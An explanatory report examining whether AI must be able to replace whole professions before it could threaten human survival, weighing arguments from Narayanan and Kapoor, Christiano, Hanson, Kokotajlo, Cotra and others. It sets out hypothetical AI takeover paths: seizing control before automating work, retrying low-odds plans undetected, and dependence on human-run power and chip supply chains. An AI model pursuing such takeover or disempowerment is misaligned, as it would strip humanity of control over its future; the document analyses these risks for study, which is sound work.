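# Whether AI must be able to replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival

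## What the claim says

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people who use them, cause human extinction or otherwise irreversibly ruin humanity's future. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some sceptics doubt that machines will ever be capable enough, and others doubt that capable machines would have any drive to take control. Still others note that accountants and plumbers still go to work, and argue that a technology that cannot yet do an accountant's job cannot end the human species.

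The necessity claim holds that AI poses no existential risk until it can fully replace human professions. People mostly make this argument informally, and no canonical text sets it out in full. The nearest published ideas come from the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2015, Ng likened the fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there, but he was talking about when to start worrying. Cotra's concept of self-sufficient AI describes what AI would need to carry on alone, namely systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. Neither idea amounts to the necessity claim, so anyone who wants to assess it has to reconstruct it first.

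### Necessary, sufficient, usually first

A condition is necessary for a result when the result cannot happen without it. Oxygen is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient, since most rooms contain oxygen and never catch fire.

S(t) means that AI can fully replace human professions at time t, and R(t) means that AI could cause an existential catastrophe at time t. The necessity claim is that R(t) implies S(t) at every t, so AI could not cause an existential catastrophe at any time when it cannot fully replace human professions. Sufficiency would be the reverse, that S(t) implies R(t). A sceptic can accept the necessity claim and still think that AI able to replace human professions would be perfectly safe.

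People tend to confuse this claim with a weaker one, that replacement usually comes first. Most children walk before they can read, but a child who never walks can still learn to read. Evidence about the order of events supports only the weaker claim. To show that replacement must come first, the sceptic needs to identify something that a catastrophe requires and that only AI capable of replacing whole professions would have.

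### Tasks, occupations and the word "replace"

A task is one piece of work, such as suturing a wound. An occupation is the full set of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that a worker handles. A surgeon, for example, also decides whether to operate, is responsible for the outcome and talks to the family. Full occupational substitution means AI can do everything an occupation requires, with no human left in the role.

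Research at AI companies shows that AI can take over most of a central task in an occupation without replacing the people who work in it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that its maker, Anthropic, merged into its codebase. Anthropic still employs human researchers. In August 2026, AI completed only 26% of the company's research and development (R&D) work with no more than high-level human supervision, according to the company's own figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

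The most careful published thresholds come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used two:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, which means that unaided machines could do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

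Both definitions came with instructions for respondents to ignore any way in which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a jury member, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues note that if occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so forecasts for the two should nearly coincide. Their respondents nonetheless put full automation of labour more than sixty years later than automation of all tasks, as in two earlier surveys, and the researchers do not know why. The wording may have contributed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after a series of specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher). The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024)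 suggests that respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken automation to require adoption despite being instructed otherwise.

Both of those slips are available to anyone who makes the necessity claim, usually without a definition in front of them.

"Replace human professions" can mean replacing one occupation, all desk work (whatever a person can do at a computer), or all work, including physical work such as that of electricians and nurses. If one occupation is enough, it matters which one. When AI Impacts asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers fell under "computer and mathematical", with 91 write-ins, as Grace and colleagues report. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests nearly the opposite: companies may well automate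 AI R&D before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and brings a large competitive advantage. A sceptic who counts AI research as a profession may therefore have picked a threshold that AI passes early.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) add to the confusion, because people often use "AGI" and "AI that can do every job" interchangeably. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, dates that wording to 2018 and lists it alongside a 1997 definition, which required AI usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a similar definition: machines that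 collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. "Most" and "more than 90%" both allow for some work that AI can't do as well as people. AGI in OpenAI's sense could arrive before AI can wire a house, for example, so "no danger before AGI" is a weaker claim than "no danger before AI can replace every profession".

The other slip, over the word "can", is to confuse capability, which is what AI could do if people used it, with deployment, which is what people use it for. The AI Impacts definition is about capability. Labour counts as fully automatable once machines could be built for every occupation, even if nobody has built any. Employment figures measure deployment. A hospital may keep its radiologists for reasons of law, cost or habit long after a machine could do their work, so continued employment is only indirect evidence about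 capability.

The gap between tasks and occupations also creates a problem for the sceptic. Suppose AI could do every task in a notary's day but could not replace the notary, because the law demands a human signature. It is hard to see why that requirement would keep anyone safe. The necessity claim is more believable when AI still lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe, but occupations also require many things that causing a catastrophe does not.

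### What counts as existential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Such a risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, human extinction, requires humanity to die out. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently before reaching technological maturity, reaches maturity with flaws that cannot be fixed, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this severity "terminal", and his examples of a terminal outcome for one person included a life sentence in prison as well as death.

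In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. She rejects any definition by extinction alone because it would leave out a totalitarian regime that technology has made permanent. Such a regime need not be certain to last forever, since she also counts the arrival of a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling as an existential catastrophe.

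Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general. Greaves allows that, from an impartial point of view, artificial successors could replace humans without catastrophe if they had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. The dispute about professions concerns the survival of human beings, so this report counts the end of humans as an existential catastrophe whatever comes after them.

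Not every disaster counts as a threat to human survival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, such as economic collapse through mass unemployment. It uses "existential" for extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

Assessing the necessity claim requires distinguishing between extinction, AI takeover and disempowerment. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their future. This could happen through a takeover that humans survive. People might also gradually hand decisions over to AI until they could no longer take any of them back.

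### The readings side by side

Some of these readings imply others. If no catastrophe is possible until AI can do all work, then none is possible until it can do all desk work, or until it can do one occupation, because AI that can do all work can also do those. A reading that makes deployment necessary also makes capability necessary, because AI cannot fill a job it is unable to do. Similarly, a reading that rules out every kind of existential catastrophe also rules out extinction. The strongest reading is therefore that no existential catastrophe is possible until AI has actually taken over all work. The weakest is that AI cannot cause extinction until it can do at least one occupation. A counterexample to the weakest reading refutes all the others, but the reverse need not hold.

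The table gives a first impression of each combination. "Plausible" means there is an obvious reason to think the threshold is necessary, "doubtful" means there is an obvious way around it, and "open" means both are true.

| What AI must replace | Sense of "can replace" | Extinction | AI takeover with survivors | Disempowerment without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation | Capability | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
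| One occupation | Deployment | Open | Doubtful | Plausible |
| All desk work | Capability | Plausible | Open | Open |
| All desk work | Deployment | Open | Doubtful | Open |
| All work | Capability | Plausible | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| All work | Deployment | Open | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The sceptic's case looks strongest in the extinction column. AI systems run on electricity and chips that human workers supply, and an AI that killed those workers without being able to do their jobs would soon stop running. Deployment is marked "open" in that column because being able to design repair robots isn't enough to keep a power station running. Someone must already have built the robots, though they need not have taken anyone's job. If humans survive a takeover, they can keep doing the physical work under orders, which mostly removes the case for requiring AI to do all work. Only for disempowerment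 without a takeover does deployment seem the natural sense of "replace", since people would lose their influence by giving up their roles. Even then, giving up the roles in ministries, newsrooms and banks might be enough.

These verdicts all leave out people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Someone who wants to build a pathogen with AI's help does not need an AI that can do a whole job. If that route to extinction is credible, every "plausible" in the extinction column is in doubt, including the one in the top row.

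### What would refute it

The necessity claim is universal, so a single exception refutes it. The exception must be a credible path by which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe before it could replace human professions, in whichever sense the sceptic has chosen. The path doesn't have to be likely, but it must end in existential catastrophe, and AI must help cause that outcome. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would be terrible but would not refute the claim, and neither would a nuclear war in which AI made no difference.

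Grey and Segerie distinguish three causes of catastrophe that could supply counterexamples to the claim: misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor brings about. Systemic effects are awkward counterexamples because, when the loss of human work itself does the damage, the catastrophe happens while workers are being replaced. It then refutes the claim only if partial replacement is enough to cause it.

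Whether the necessity claim holds can also depend on when the catastrophe is taken to occur. An AI system might use a handful of abilities to gain control of the world, spend ten years having robots built that can do all human work, and only then let humanity die. If the catastrophe is dated to the deaths, replacement came first and the claim holds. But people lost their last chance to prevent the outcome ten years earlier, and this point of no return is the date that matters to anyone deciding what to do. One of Greaves's cases supports using the earlier date. In it, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public finds out only later, if ever. Greaves is inclined to place the catastrophe at the seizure of power and to treat the discovery merely as evidence of it.

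The word "credible" means that a critic cannot refute the sceptic's claim by describing a merely possible scenario, since almost anything is possible. Greaves remarks that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. The sceptic, in turn, cannot reasonably mean that the risk before replacement is exactly zero, so "no existential risk" has to mean a negligible one.

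Even a good argument that the risk is negligible might be wrong, so some risk remains. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger than that probability. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the case for the necessity claim, and thinks that if the case fails there is a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe before AI can replace whole professions. The remaining risk is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, even if there is no risk when the argument is sound. These inputs are only illustrative, but a sceptic who calls the remaining risk negligible has to defend a value for each.

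## The argument that machines would take the jobs first

Every employer who tries out an AI system runs a small test of what AI can do. Employers want to save on wages, and they soon stop paying for a system that makes expensive mistakes. The sceptic's main argument treats the results as evidence about safety: if AI can't do an accountant's job with colleagues on hand to help, it is in no position to defeat every government on Earth. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

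1. To overpower humanity, an AI system would have to plan far ahead, act reliably and judge unfamiliar situations well, in an open world where people were trying to stop it.
2. Ordinary occupations require the same abilities in smaller measure.
3. Therefore, AI that cannot do ordinary occupations cannot overpower humanity.
4. AI improves gradually, and employers pay for useful systems once they exist.
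5. Therefore, weaker systems will transform work before stronger ones can threaten anyone.

Steps 1 to 3 concern difficulty and steps 4 and 5 concern timing. A sceptic can accept either part without the other. If the difficulty argument is sound, it proves that AI must be able to replace whole professions before it can take over, because a takeover requires something that AI unable to do a job would lack. The timing argument can show at most that replacement normally comes first. Neither argument covers people who use AI as a weapon, since they supply their own planning and judgement.

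### Harder than any job

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provide the best material for the difficulty argument. They compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish an AI system's capability to solve specified tasks from its power to change its surroundings. That power depends on whether people let the system spend money, give orders or run experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold it however capable AI becomes, and that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without supervision. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humans could no longer stay in control.

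A sceptic can extend this argument to jobs, one of the main ways institutions hand out power. A bank lets a new loan officer approve small loans before large ones, and a hospital supervises a junior surgeon for years. If banks don't yet trust AI with small loans, nobody will soon put it in charge of an army, and it would presumably be harder for AI to seize that power than to be given it.

The sceptic's second reason is reliability. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan describes how his team measured reliability separately from accuracy. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it close to useless without a human checking. The team looked at this consistency, and at whether agents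 coped with small changes in their environment, whether they could tell when they had failed, and whether people could undo the damage. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Unreliability matters much more in long plans. Suppose an AI gets each step of a plan right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It would complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI trying to overpower humanity would also face opponents who respond to its actions, a difficulty it wouldn't have in a job like bookkeeping.

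*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the sceptic some further support. Its case for concern rests on several properties occurring together, including work across many domains, use of external tools, long sequences of action and wide deployment, but it grants that none of them establishes an existential outcome. It warns that evidence of severe disruption falls well short of evidence of extinction.

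But an employer needs a system that succeeds almost every time, whereas an AI trying to seize power might need to succeed only once. A plan with a 1% chance of success, tried 500 times independently, has about a 99% chance of working at least once. Repetition helps only if people miss the failed attempts or do nothing about them, and the sceptic can reply that early failures would put everyone on guard. That may well be right, but then the difficulty argument relies on the timing argument.

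### Uneven abilities

Step 2 assumes that jobs and world domination lie on a single scale of difficulty, with world domination at the top. This is a reasonable approximation for humans, since someone who could organise a coup could probably also learn to run a warehouse, but it is much less obvious for AI.

An occupation and a takeover each require minimum levels of certain abilities, such as planning, persuasion, programming and manual dexterity. Step 3 follows only if a takeover requires at least as much of every ability as the occupation does. If the occupation requires even one ability that a takeover doesn't, AI could fail at the job and still succeed at the takeover. If the claim is that AI must be able to replace all professions, a takeover would have to require a surgeon's dexterity and a nursery teacher's patience, and it is hard to see why it would.

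The inference is far safer for a single undemanding occupation, since an AI that can't do data entry surely can't overpower humanity. But AI may pass that threshold early, or may have passed it already, so it offers sceptics little reassurance. A higher threshold, such as all desk work, would be more reassuring, but it includes more abilities that a takeover might not need.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson recalls that in the 1960s people expected a machine that could master chess to be able to do anything. They had underestimated the range of problems and environments that other tasks involve. Sceptics usually cite chess to show that impressive performance in one area need not carry over to others, and they are right that a brilliant AI mathematician need not be a brilliant general. But the same point counts against step 3, because an AI's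 inability to do radiology may also reveal little about its ability at other tasks.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is uneven. They describe it as superhuman in many ways but lacking a toddler's understanding of the world in others, and they expect it to have transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike. They also point out that whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on the world as well as on the system. For example, AI cannot replace medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people, and they think society should refuse. As with the notary's signature, the obstacle is then permission rather than skill, so step 3 no longer follows.

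A takeover may need some permissions too, as the sceptic could respond, but the sceptic would have to show that they are the same permissions a profession needs. A rule that keeps AI out of clinical trials, for example, does not keep it out of a computer network.

### Jobs that outlast the machines

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The New Republic (2024) published an essay by a second-year radiology resident who had been in college when Hinton said this. By that year the profession faced its largest shortage in history, and some centres had backlogs of several months.

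The resident finds it "telling" that Hinton has since moved on to warning about extinction. Readers can take this to mean that because Hinton was wrong about radiologists, he may also be wrong about extinction. The resident doesn't draw that conclusion and admits to being in no position to disprove him. The point is a fair criticism of Hinton's confidence. In 2023 he said machines would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, and in the 2026 keynote, near the end of his original ten years, Narayanan reported that radiology employment had grown.

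How much this supports the necessity claim depends on why radiologists still have jobs. One reason is that the machines weren't good enough, and step 3 depends on evidence of this kind. The resident wrote that deep learning couldn't do what a radiologist does, and had only one rudimentary AI package at work. At least 76% of the nearly 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices approved in the United States were for radiology, yet most applications remained theoretical.

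Other reasons have little to do with machines' abilities. Radiologists carry out procedures and oversee scans as well as reading images, and they take on new work as techniques change. Some of the resident's teachers remembered replacing the fluid around a patient's brain with air so that the brain would show up on an X-ray. Cheaper readings can also raise the demand for radiologists, because doctors order more scans.

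The law might also require a hospital with a perfect image reader to pay a licensed doctor to make the diagnosis, and the hospital would worry about how a jury would treat a machine's mistake. Limits on training places keep radiologists scarce, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without reducing their number. Legal barriers may partly reflect the machines' weaknesses, and legislators might relax them if AI were plainly better. But if AI's accuracy jumped tomorrow, the licensing rules, insurance contracts and training places would still be there next year.

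The economist Michael Webb gives a purer example in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, because here the machine already existed. Telephone operators once connected calls by plugging cables into a board. By Webb's account, an automatic version existed in 1892, but the number of operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was the country's largest employer. The last manual operator's job disappeared around 1980, roughly 90 years after the invention.

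Webb's explanation is that AT&T had to pay a large fixed sum to convert each exchange, whatever its size. If, for illustration, a conversion cost as much as 50 operators earn in a year, an exchange with 500 operators would recover the money in about five weeks, while a rural exchange with one operator would take 50 years. AT&T therefore started with the big cities and left the smallest places until last.

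Early automatic switches were presumably worse than later ones, so delay in adopting them accounts for only part of the 90 years. But AT&T's payroll in 1920 would still have been a very bad guide to whether a machine could connect a call, and today's payrolls could be a similarly bad guide to what AI could do. The economics that protected rural operators also don't apply to a takeover, which might need only one system to work once, not a machine installed in every small town.

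### Gradual progress and early warnings

The timing argument assumes that progress will be gradual enough, and employers eager enough to adopt AI, for people to see large effects on work before AI becomes dangerous. This could be true even if there is no single scale of difficulty.

Hanson defends the claim that progress will be gradual. In the AI Impacts interview, he says innovation is usually not very "lumpy", meaning that not much of it comes in a few large jumps. Highly cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is much the same in every academic field. The performance of the best locomotive in each year since about 1800 also rises fairly smoothly. If AI behaves like other technologies, it will improve through many small advances, and people will see "concrete signatures" of trouble before it is too late to act. He compares this to car crashes, which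 are small and local, so engineers can learn from real crashes instead of having to imagine them in advance.

He was arguing about when to work on AI risk, and he thought 2019 was too early for most of that work. At the time he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but his point about warnings doesn't depend on that estimate. He also accepted that some problems come without useful warning. He thought a sudden, concentrated takeoff was possible but that other people overestimated its probability.

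Hanson's proposed early-warning system comes close to using jobs as a gauge of danger. He had studied a dataset that rates how automated about 800 American job categories are, on a scale of one to five. About 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation between jobs, and the pattern had hardly changed in 20 years. A break in that pattern might signal that AI was starting to matter. But Hanson also found that when a job became more or less automated, the number of people doing it and their wages barely changed, so on that evidence employment is a poor indicator even of automation. He added that the data would track AI's actual effects and not "extreme tail possibilities", which usually include existential risks.

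Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the gradual view its best-known form in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. By Christiano's test, quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly doubles in eight years before it doubles in two. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore see unprecedented growth before the most extreme period begins.

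Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one. A somewhat worse version of AGI would still be enormously useful, so someone would build and sell it first. He thinks this pattern has held very well in the past, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The usual counterexample is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, who are similar animals with vastly different effects on the world. He considers the comparison weak because evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies work hard to make each system useful.

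A "slow" takeoff in this argument could take only a few years. Bostrom calls a takeoff that lasts months or years "moderate" and reserves "slow" for decades or centuries, as AI Impacts notes. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In that scenario machines would take the jobs first, but the warning might last only three or four years.

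Christiano takes AI risk seriously, and Hanson has criticised his account of how AI could go badly wrong. One of Christiano's remarks also counts against the view that early AI would be harmless. He wrote that even an early, inferior AGI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. He thinks such an AI will be less dangerous because other AI systems will already have transformed the world by the time it appears. If something stopped those systems from spreading, the same AI could be very dangerous, even though it might have replaced few or no workers by then.

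### Economic growth and the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He says the date that matters is the point of no return, which could fall on the day a dangerous system finishes training, or even years earlier. He thinks there is a good chance it will come before growth in world output speeds up.

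Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but possibly from different abilities and after different delays. The point of no return can come first even if the abilities that cause it arrive later, provided they take effect quickly enough to more than make up for the later start. Suppose the dangerous abilities arrive two years after the economically useful ones, but businesses need five years to change the economy while a dangerous AI needs only one year to secure its position. The point of no return then comes three years after the useful abilities arrive, and two years before growth accelerates.

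AI in this example gained the abilities that drive growth before the dangerous ones. It is therefore a counterexample to "no danger until AI *has* transformed work" and leaves "no danger until AI *can* transform work" untouched. Kokotajlo wasn't writing about the necessity claim, and his scenarios differ in which version they threaten:

| Kokotajlo's scenario | Why growth might not have accelerated yet | Could "no danger until AI *can* replace professions" still hold? |
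|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | Businesses have had no time to adopt it | Yes, since the ability to do jobs may arrive with everything else |
| Superpowers hoard their best AI | The technology isn't for sale | Yes |
| One AI that costs $1 million a day guides a political faction | It is far too expensive to replace workers | Only if "can replace" ignores cost |
| AI gains political or military control | Those skills turned out to be easier than the ones that speed up an economy | No, if they also come before professional skills |
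| AI persuasion tools wreck public reasoning | They needn't make workers more productive | No |
| Someone uses destructive technology | Destruction may be easier than growth | No |

The AI Impacts survey's definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Under that definition, an AI that could do anything a minister's staff can do, but at $1 million a day, could not replace a single adviser. Similar concerns about cost kept the operator at the rural telephone exchange. Kokotajlo points out that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheap later.

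Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. He doesn't list them, and many people would dispute the number. But if even one such actor exists, the ability to destroy the world doesn't require the ability to run its economy. A sceptic who thinks AI is an exception would need a reason specific to AI.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth really picked up only around 1850. By then, he argues, non-Europeans had long since passed their own point of no return. When a commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that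 growth was already unusual by 1700, Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 as the time when growth began to look unusual, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

The precedent shows that conquest can come before an economic transformation. But the conquerors were human beings who could collectively do every job their victims could do, so their success isn't evidence that an invader unable to farm, build or keep accounts could have won. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

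Economic output can also be a poor measure of what AI can do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, so that very strong AI tools exist without making everybody rich. Very different levels of AI ability can also produce almost the same output figures. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper to produce and leaves the other half unchanged. The same resources now produce about 1.8 baskets instead of one. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, they still produce only about 2.0.

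Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some useful applications should speed up growth first. He replies that speeding up growth means automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and he doesn't find it crazy to suppose that those tasks would include enough to make at least one point of no return possible. The number is only an example, but the reply is a good one. With so many useful applications, some will probably arrive early, but growth speeds up only once a large share of them have arrived and businesses have adopted them.

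Kokotajlo later stood by the essay and said he thought most AI risk came from scenarios in which the point of no return precedes faster growth. He reported that Christiano remained unconvinced because he expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products. Companies would then have months or years to deploy a system, and speed up the economy with it, before anyone built a substantially better one. In terms of the dates above, this would make g small. Christiano could also argue that growth reflects other kinds of power, including military power, so an AI strong enough to threaten the world should usually have a visible effect on economic output first.

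This is a serious answer for software, which a company can change in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for hospitals, courts and power grids. Webb notes that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. Kokotajlo calls his own arguments inconclusive and says the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. He also agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than GDP, since investors can respond long before output does. He thereby partly concedes step 4, because money probably will flow to AI before AI becomes dangerous, but it doesn't follow that anyone will have lost a job by then.

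### Whether "first" amounts to "necessary"

A sceptic cannot easily accept both Christiano's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The timing argument depends on work changing quickly once useful AI exists. Otherwise, dangerous AI may arrive while employers are still reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to take decades. In his keynote, Narayanan compares it to the 40 years it took to rebuild factories around electric power, and he says the slowest stage has barely begun. If he is right, most professions could survive a long period of very capable AI, and their survival would be weak evidence about the risk.

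In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is about slow adoption, while the safety argument is mainly that people can control AI even if its goals are wrong, and that doing so isn't especially hard. They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This resembles the necessity claim but doesn't imply it, because a company can deploy one AI system with dangerous access while every profession remains intact. *AGI is not a milestone* also leaves out military AI, and one of Kokotajlo's main scenarios involves military control.

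Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that AI's effects could jump suddenly, even while adoption elsewhere stayed slow, if AI systems began to improve themselves without limit. They doubt this but say they could be wrong. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens challenges the argument on the same point. She grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but they could still speed up later, and she denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

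Christiano's own uncertainty is hard to square with the claim that AI must be able to replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having taken over the gradualist position from Hanson, but reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A sceptic who relies on gradual progress for safety is therefore relying on something that its leading defender considers uncertain. However, a fast takeoff needn't end in catastrophe, and AI might briefly be able to do every job before it did anything terrible.

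Even if Christiano is right that AI will transform work before it becomes dangerous, it could still become dangerous before it can replace most professions. His test is based on economic output, which could double in four years while AI did most of the work in some professions and none in others. In Davidson's model, AI takes three years to go from 20% to 100% of human jobs, and the timing argument does not show that those years would be safe.

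The most believable conclusion from steps 4 and 5 is that large, visible changes to work will probably come before AI can take over the world, so their absence is some evidence that the danger isn't immediate. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people take to adopt a technology once it can do the work. That delay was short for coding assistants and very long for automatic telephone exchanges. The necessity claim needs more support than this forecast provides, and the obvious place to look for it is the power stations and chip factories that human workers keep running.

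## The argument that AI cannot outlive the workers it depends on

AI software runs on chips that need electricity and cooling. People keep the power on, repair the cooling systems, replace failed chips, and mine, refine and ship the materials for new ones. An AI that killed all these workers before it could do their work would soon stop running.

Unlike the sceptic's arguments about difficulty and timing, this one rests on a physical requirement that intelligence alone can't meet. An AI might be a better strategist than any living general and still have no way to replace a blown fuse.

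Dependence on workers could protect people in two ways. It could deter an AI that wants to survive from killing everyone, because the AI would not last without the workers. It could also stop an AI that doesn't want to survive, if the power fails while some people are still alive. Whether the power fails in time depends on how the AI kills people and how long that takes.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list what would have to run without people before a superintelligent AI could decide that humans were superfluous: mining, global shipping, the trade in precious metals, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction, the laying of internet cables and all the logistics in between. Until then, they argue, humans are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. A superintelligence would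 presumably notice this and try to preserve them, so they expect mutualism rather than competition. They also expect robotics to advance far more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly, and they call each major step towards full automation a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people without being able to do every job, for instance if a government built it into its nuclear forces. But they dispute that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should be a global priority, and their list amounts to a set of occupations that AI would have to take over first.

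### From the quartz mine to the power grid

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) describes the work AI systems would have to do for themselves if they ran on hardware like today's. They would operate robots to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines. They would also have to put up giant buildings to hold the chips and build power sources to run them.

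People work at every one of these stages. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss some of that work in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, points out that if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, known as fabs. People are there because machines break down and because a machine may need settings that only a few people know. He says thousands of workers in Taiwan have this kind of knowledge, which is called tacit because the people who have it have never fully written it down and perhaps couldn't.

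Once the chips are in a data centre, someone has to connect it to the rest of the world. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Power stations need people to maintain them and eventually to build their replacements.

The loss of some of these workers would affect an AI much sooner than the loss of others. The chips might stop within days if the crews at power stations died, but the deaths of the quartz miners might have little effect for years, because existing chips would keep working until they wore out. An AI with a secure source of power might therefore have some time to build the robots it lacked. Cotra thinks AI systems could struggle to do this quickly enough after a sudden human die-off, though she allows that they might find a creative solution.

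It is also hard to say where AI's supply chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that sustain AI from the rest of the economy, given the many thousands of components involved. A company might profit from training a robot to run a lithography machine, but it has less reason to train one to make an obscure valve. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots will do most of this work. Language models learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical skills to follow a similar pattern.

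### What counts as self-sufficient

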